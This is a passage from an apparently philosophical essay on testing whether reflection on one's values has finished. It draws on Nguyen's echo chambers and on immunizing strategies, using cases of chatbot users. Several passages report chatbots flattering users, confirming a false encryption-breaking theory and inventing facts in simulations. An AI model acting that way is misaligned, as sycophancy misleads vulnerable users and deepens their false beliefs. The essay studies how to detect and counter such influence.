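Reflection can close because objections don't reach a person or because he gives them no weight. Nguyen, in *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles*, calls the social versions of these conditions epistemic bubbles and echo chambers. An epistemic bubble leaves out relevant voices, often by accident, as when someone gets all his news from like-minded friends. An echo chamber discredits them, because its members' beliefs include reasons to distrust anyone who disagrees. Hearing the missing voices can burst a bubble, but in an echo chamber it may have no effect or even strengthen its members' beliefs.

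Brooks was mostly in a bubble. ChatGPT had given him a reason to discount the experts' silence, but he had no reason to discount Gemini, so he took its verdict seriously. Torres was closer to an echo chamber, since he had learned to see even a message urging him to get help as the work of the "Pattern".

Nguyen uses the philosopher Endre Begby's idea of evidential preemption to explain how an echo chamber can turn criticism into support. For example, a cult leader might teach that ghosts from Mars control everyone outside the group, and that these people will call the group mad. When outsiders do, the followers hear only what they expected, and the leader's correct prediction seems to be a reason to trust him more.

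That reason is flawed because outsiders would object to a false doctrine about ghosts at least as often as to a true one. Suppose a follower thinks there is a 50% chance that the leader is reliable. She expects a reliable leader's prediction to come true 95% of the time and an unreliable leader's 50% of the time. When the outsiders object as predicted, her trust rises to about 66%. If she used 95% for both, her trust would stay at 50%.

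*Immunizing Strategies and Epistemic Defense Mechanisms* (Boudry and Braeckman, 2011) distinguishes between arguments that believers bring in from outside to protect a belief system and protective features of the system itself. Brooks's explanation for the lack of replies was closer to a built-in feature. If he had broken the world's encryption, security agencies might well have watched him and said nothing, so his theory could account for the silence.

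Boudry and Braeckman also describe how a skilled pseudoscientist switches between versions of a theory. They borrow the philosopher Nicholas Shackel's comparison with a motte and bailey, a medieval castle with a strong tower beside open land. The owner wants to live on the land but retreats to the tower when attacked. Tao noticed a similar ambiguity in Brooks's theory, and people can do the same with values. Hannah might tell her brother only that she needs some Sundays to herself, which he can hardly dispute, and then go on living as if she owed her parents nothing, without ever answering his objections to that stronger view.

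None of this proves that a belief is wrong. As Nguyen points out, an opponent of the Nazis in Germany during their rise would have been wise to distrust most people and expect them to undermine her beliefs. Her beliefs would have looked much like those of someone in an echo chamber, but her distrust was justified, and she could see that only by knowing about the people around her.

Good habits of thought don't guarantee a way out either. Nguyen imagines a teenager whose parents, relatives and teachers all belong to an echo chamber. The teenager eagerly seeks out new sources and checks each one against everything learned so far. But those earlier lessons all came from the echo chamber, so outside sources keep failing the check. The teenager is neither lazy nor gullible, and would have good reason to be proud of this careful work.

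### What a test has to do

Reflective stability fails as a test because people whose reflection has closed pass it about as easily as people who have finished.

Suppose 80% of people who have finished reflecting would pass a better test, and 40% of people whose reflection has closed would also pass. If the two groups are the same size, passing raises the chance that someone has finished from 50% to 67%. Passing three such tests would raise it to 89% if the tests fail for unrelated reasons. But if the same bias helps a person pass all three, the second and third tests add nothing.

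### Asking a source that has not seen the conversation

Brooks could have made his check with Gemini stronger by presenting the theory as the work of someone he doubted, which would have made a flattering answer less likely. He could also have tested his claim directly by asking someone else to encrypt a message and then trying to read it himself.

If Hannah described her situation to a new chatbot as if it were a friend's, the description would still come from Hannah, who by May remembers her mother's remarks about her clothes more vividly than her father's night drive. Brooks's summary contained the false claims, so a reader could spot them. Hannah's summary might contain no false claims, and a stranger could judge only whether her decision made sense given her account.

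Asking more chatbots may not help much. Nguyen borrows Wittgenstein's example of a man who reads the same headline in several copies of one newspaper and becomes surer of it each time. Chatbots from different companies are less alike than those copies, but their developers train them on overlapping text and in similar ways. Suppose each of five models would approve a certain kind of bad idea 30% of the time. All five would approve it only about once in 400 times if their mistakes were independent, but 30% of the time if they all made the same mistakes.

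Users can also produce agreement by choosing whom to ask. Nguyen gives the example of a believer in the Paleo diet who trusts people because they believe in it too, then takes comfort from their agreement. A user who asks the five independent models one at a time, stopping at the first approval, has an 83% chance of getting approval. But agreement between sources that depend on one another can still have some value. Most scientists who accept climate change haven't analysed the data themselves, but Nguyen thinks their agreement carries weight because they have good reasons for trusting the specialists.

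For questions of value, it is also hard to know which second source to trust. Nguyen, in *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, calls a subject a cognitive island if people need expertise in it to recognize an expert. Cars are not a cognitive island, because anyone can judge a mechanic by whether the car starts. Particle physics can be checked indirectly, because nuclear engineers rely on it and anyone can see that reactors work. Morality may have neither kind of check, in which case people have to use their own moral judgment to choose a moral adviser. Someone with fairly good judgment may choose well and improve, but a member of the Ku Klux Klan will probably choose someone who makes him worse. Nguyen calls this a runaway personal echo chamber, and it can happen to conscientious, sincere people.

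He still allows that moral advice can be useful. In one of his examples, an academic adviser named Scott keeps challenging his student's views with new arguments. After thinking them over, the student usually finds Scott's arguments better than his own, so he has reason to believe Scott knows more than he does. Hannah could look for a similar record. A chatbot whose points she had often resisted and later accepted would be a better second source than one she had liked from the start, though she would have to make sure it hadn't just worn her down.

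### Stating the opposite view

On his first night, Brooks could have opened a new conversation with ChatGPT, said that a friend had come up with the theory, and added that it looked like nonsense to him. If ChatGPT had also agreed that it was nonsense, he would have learned that its agreement was no evidence for the theory. A new conversation matters because, in the real chat logs, chatbots tended to stay consistent with what they had already written.

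Ghosh and colleagues suggest a version of this test, in which the user leans a different way in each of several separate conversations. It works best on factual questions. If Hannah said in a new conversation that she had decided to keep going to lunch, the chatbot might support her again. That could be flattery, but a thoughtful friend might also support either decision, since both could be part of a good life. She would learn more from the considerations the chatbot raises than from its verdict. A fair adviser would mention both her father's drive and her mother's criticism whichever way she leaned, while a sycophantic one might dwell on the drive only when she wanted to keep going.

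A chatbot with a consistent bias would pass the test. If it favoured independence whatever its users thought, it would argue against the lunches, and Hannah might admire it for standing up to her. The test also examines the chatbot, not Hannah, so if she finds out that its support was worthless, she loses one reason for her decision but may have others.

Two assistants arguing for opposite sides would spare her from pretending. But she might just follow whichever spoke last, as some participants may have done when Costello, Pelrine and colleagues' chatbot promoted a conspiracy theory and then corrected its claims. Hannah could hear the two cases again a month later in the opposite order. If her decision changed with the order, she would have good reason to think she hadn't finished reflecting.

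### Starting again, and taking time away

The philosopher Thomas Kelly holds that what a person can reasonably believe depends on their total evidence, not the order in which it arrived. Nguyen's teenager violates this principle by rejecting the outside world's evidence after hearing the echo chamber's beliefs first. Someone who had heard the outside evidence first would probably have found those beliefs absurd.

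Nguyen's way out is a "social epistemic reboot". The teenager would suspend all beliefs, including those about whom to trust, and then rebuild them while giving every source the same tentative trust. Descartes also proposed to throw out his beliefs and start again, but accepting only what he was certain of. Nguyen allows people to trust others, because nobody can learn much alone.

Brooks could more simply have asked about pi again in several new conversations and compared where they led. A second one seems very unlikely to have arrived at Chronoarithmics. In Chandra and colleagues' simulations, a naive user who starts undecided and talks to a fully sycophantic bot that may invent facts is as likely to become certain of the falsehood as of the truth. If she had five long conversations, forgetting each before the next, all five would reach the same answer only one time in 16. With an impartial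 bot, nearly all such conversations would eventually settle on the truth.

This works only if she starts from 50% each time. If she began each conversation 99% sure of the falsehood, the sycophantic bot would almost always confirm it, and she would have five worthless confirmations. People can't forget their conclusions on request, but an AI that predicts someone's reflection, as in coherent extrapolated volition, could at least start its predictions from many different points.

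Hannah could begin with the night her father drove to the hospital, instead of the question of when she last felt like herself at the table. If she still decided on the break, her decision would depend less on the chatbot's opening question. But a different decision wouldn't prove that her reflection had closed. Kelly's principle is about evidence for beliefs, and it isn't obvious that a similar principle should apply to values. Two people with different childhoods can reflect equally well and come to value different lives. Reaching the same answer from every starting point doesn't prove good reflection either, since the man in the custody battle would find bias wherever he started.

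Nguyen himself says the reboot may be psychologically impossible, and that people in an echo chamber have no obvious reason to attempt it, because their beliefs already explain everything they encounter. He also describes computer models by the philosopher Bert Baumgaertner in which listening to everyone equally led to good results only if confident people tended to be right. Otherwise it spread whatever beliefs were most entrenched. A chatbot that always sounds sure of itself would have a lot of influence on someone who listened this way.

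Time away from the chatbot is less drastic. Brooks spent more than 14 hours a day in the conversation, so he could get reassurance almost as soon as he had a doubt. A week without it would have let him get some sleep and face the experts' silence without that reassurance. In Ghosh and colleagues' model, false confidence fades when the flattery stops, but only because the model assumes that people drift back towards being undecided.

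In Teng and colleagues' small experiment in Hong Kong, the moral judgments that a chatbot had shifted were still different two weeks later. A conviction that survives a break from the chatbot may therefore still be one that the chatbot produced. Unlike Brooks, Hannah has also given up seeing her family, so a month without the chatbot would remove its influence without restoring theirs. Her father would be getting older while she waited, and each missed lunch might make it harder to go back.

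### Objections in the person's own words

Brooks kept asking whether he was deluded. It would have been more useful to state the best objection to his theory, which was that ChatGPT's programs hadn't broken any encryption, and say what would show that the objection was right. In trying to explain how he knew the programs had broken encryption, he might have noticed that he couldn't judge them himself.

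General requests to look for errors are a poor substitute. One therapist described a childhood friend who developed a theory of physics with a chatbot. The friend asked the chatbot to check the work for errors hundreds of times, and he was reassured that it quickly admitted any mistake he pointed out. Correcting small errors can make a theory look well tested even if nobody has questioned its main claim.

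Hannah could try to describe her mother's side of the story well enough that her mother would accept the description. Her mother would then judge whether Hannah had understood the objection, and Hannah would still have to answer it. She could also say in advance what would change her mind, such as an apology or her father falling ill. If she could think of nothing, that would be only a warning sign, because a man who would never torture anyone for money might also be unable to name anything that would change his mind, and he doesn't need to reflect further.

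People can easily pass the test for the wrong reasons, because many self-sealing beliefs already include the objections to them. The followers in Nguyen's example know exactly what outsiders will say about the ghosts, but their reply, "They say that because the ghosts control them", explains why outsiders object without answering the objection. Similarly, "Mum only says that to make me feel guilty" may be true, but Hannah's mother could still have a point.

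Articulate people also have an advantage, though a man who can't explain why he must look after his sister may understand his obligations better than someone who can argue either side. Nguyen defends vague language, such as metaphor, because it is hard to use precisely, which reminds people that they haven't finished thinking. If a chatbot writes both the objection and the reply, a user gets two clear paragraphs and may lose that reminder.

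Showing people contrary evidence doesn't always lead them to a better answer either. In Batista and Griffiths's number puzzle, people found the rule about twice as often after seeing random examples as after seeing ones that contradicted their guesses. The puzzle has a right answer and Hannah's question may not, but the result suggests she needs more than objections. She might learn more from an ordinary Sunday that nobody had arranged to persuade her than from a list of arguments for going.

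### People who remember January

Brooks did talk to friends, but none of them could judge the mathematics. They were better placed to notice that he was skipping meals and hardly sleeping.

On questions of values, people close to a person know things that a new chatbot doesn't. Hannah's brother knows what she was like in January. He might point out that she used to enjoy some of those lunches, or confirm that she had been unhappy for years.

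Nguyen argues that people judge their own conduct poorly, rely on friends to speak up when they go wrong, and take their friends' silence as a sign that nothing is seriously wrong. This can be reasonable. He borrows an example from the philosopher Sanford Goldberg, who knows that no meteor hit a major city yesterday because he would have heard about it. But silence is evidence only if other people would have noticed the problem and said so. Hannah no longer answers her family's calls, so she can't take their silence as evidence that nothing is wrong.

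People who know her also have something to lose. Her parents want her to come back, and they would object to the break whether or not it was good for her. Sometimes the family is the echo chamber. Nguyen recounts the story of Derek Black, whose neo-Nazi father had groomed Black from childhood to lead the movement. Black would have had little chance of leaving by relying on the family's judgment. At college almost everyone shunned Black, but a Jewish student, Matthew Stevenson, began inviting Black to Shabbat dinners and slowly earned Black's trust. Black eventually left the movement and spent years rebuilding a worldview.

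Nguyen thinks the trust came first and allowed outside evidence to count. If so, a patient and friendly chatbot might help people whom arguments can't reach. But Torres's trust in ChatGPT had the opposite effect, and the two kinds of trust may feel alike from the inside.

One precaution is to choose whom to consult before reaching a conclusion. In January, Hannah could have named her brother and a friend who had never met her parents, and promised to hear them both out before making any lasting decision. She would still have used her own judgment to select them, but she couldn't have excluded anyone for disagreeing with a conclusion she had not yet reached.

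### What to add to stability

Neither Nguyen nor Boudry and Braeckman propose a stopping criterion for value idealization. The conditions below are inferences from their arguments and the cases.

The earlier test asked whether a person's values V* stay the same after another round of reflection with the assistant she has been using, or R_A(V*) = V*. A stronger test would use a varied set of partners, S. It might include other assistants, people who know her, people who disagree with her, and time alone. The condition is then

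R_s(V*) = V* for every partner s in S

The equation extends the earlier one, but the reason for varying the partners is Nguyen's point that copies add no support. Brooks's belief fails the test once S includes Gemini. The man in the custody battle still passes, because he would dismiss every partner who disagreed with him.

To exclude the litigant, the criterion also has to cover how people handle objections. They should be able to state the main objections in a form their critics accept, and answer them instead of explaining away the critics. If they distrust their critics, they should have some reason besides the disagreement. This last requirement follows from Nguyen's account, in which echo chambers discredit outsiders just for being outsiders. The opponent of the Nazis could have pointed to things the Nazis had done, whereas the litigant's main evidence that the judges are biased is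 that they rule against him.

Someone has to decide who belongs in S, and there is no neutral way to do it. The philosopher Sarah McGrath, whose work Nguyen discusses, notes that there is no equivalent of an eye exam for moral vision. Any choice of partners will reflect some view about whose objections deserve a hearing, so it involves the same circularity as defining ideal conditions for reflection. Including a few people whom Hannah wouldn't have chosen reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. The Hannah who left the family and the Hannah who stayed might also both meet every condition. Both could then stop reflecting, and the criterion would provide no way to choose between them.

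It should also allow them to start again. In *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, Revel and Pénigaud (2025) make a similar recommendation about AI systems that summarize what a whole public wants. They argue that people should use such summaries as a compass and keep questioning them, because no single collective will exists independently of the procedure for finding it. They also distinguish between whether people recognize themselves in the result and whether they have weighed their aims against competing values. Hannah plainly recognizes herself in her decision, but that doesn't show she has weighed it against competing values. If her father falls ill or she has a child, she should ask again whether she has.

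Each added condition makes it more likely that people who have finished reflecting will be told to continue. If 80% of them pass each of three independent tests, only about 51% pass all three, so requiring all three would keep nearly half of them reflecting unnecessarily. How strict to be depends on how much harm a mistake would do and whether anyone could undo it. Hannah can phone her father next month if she finds that she was wrong. The builders of an AI that would act on idealized values for everyone might not be able to correct a mistake, so they would have more reason to accept the delay.
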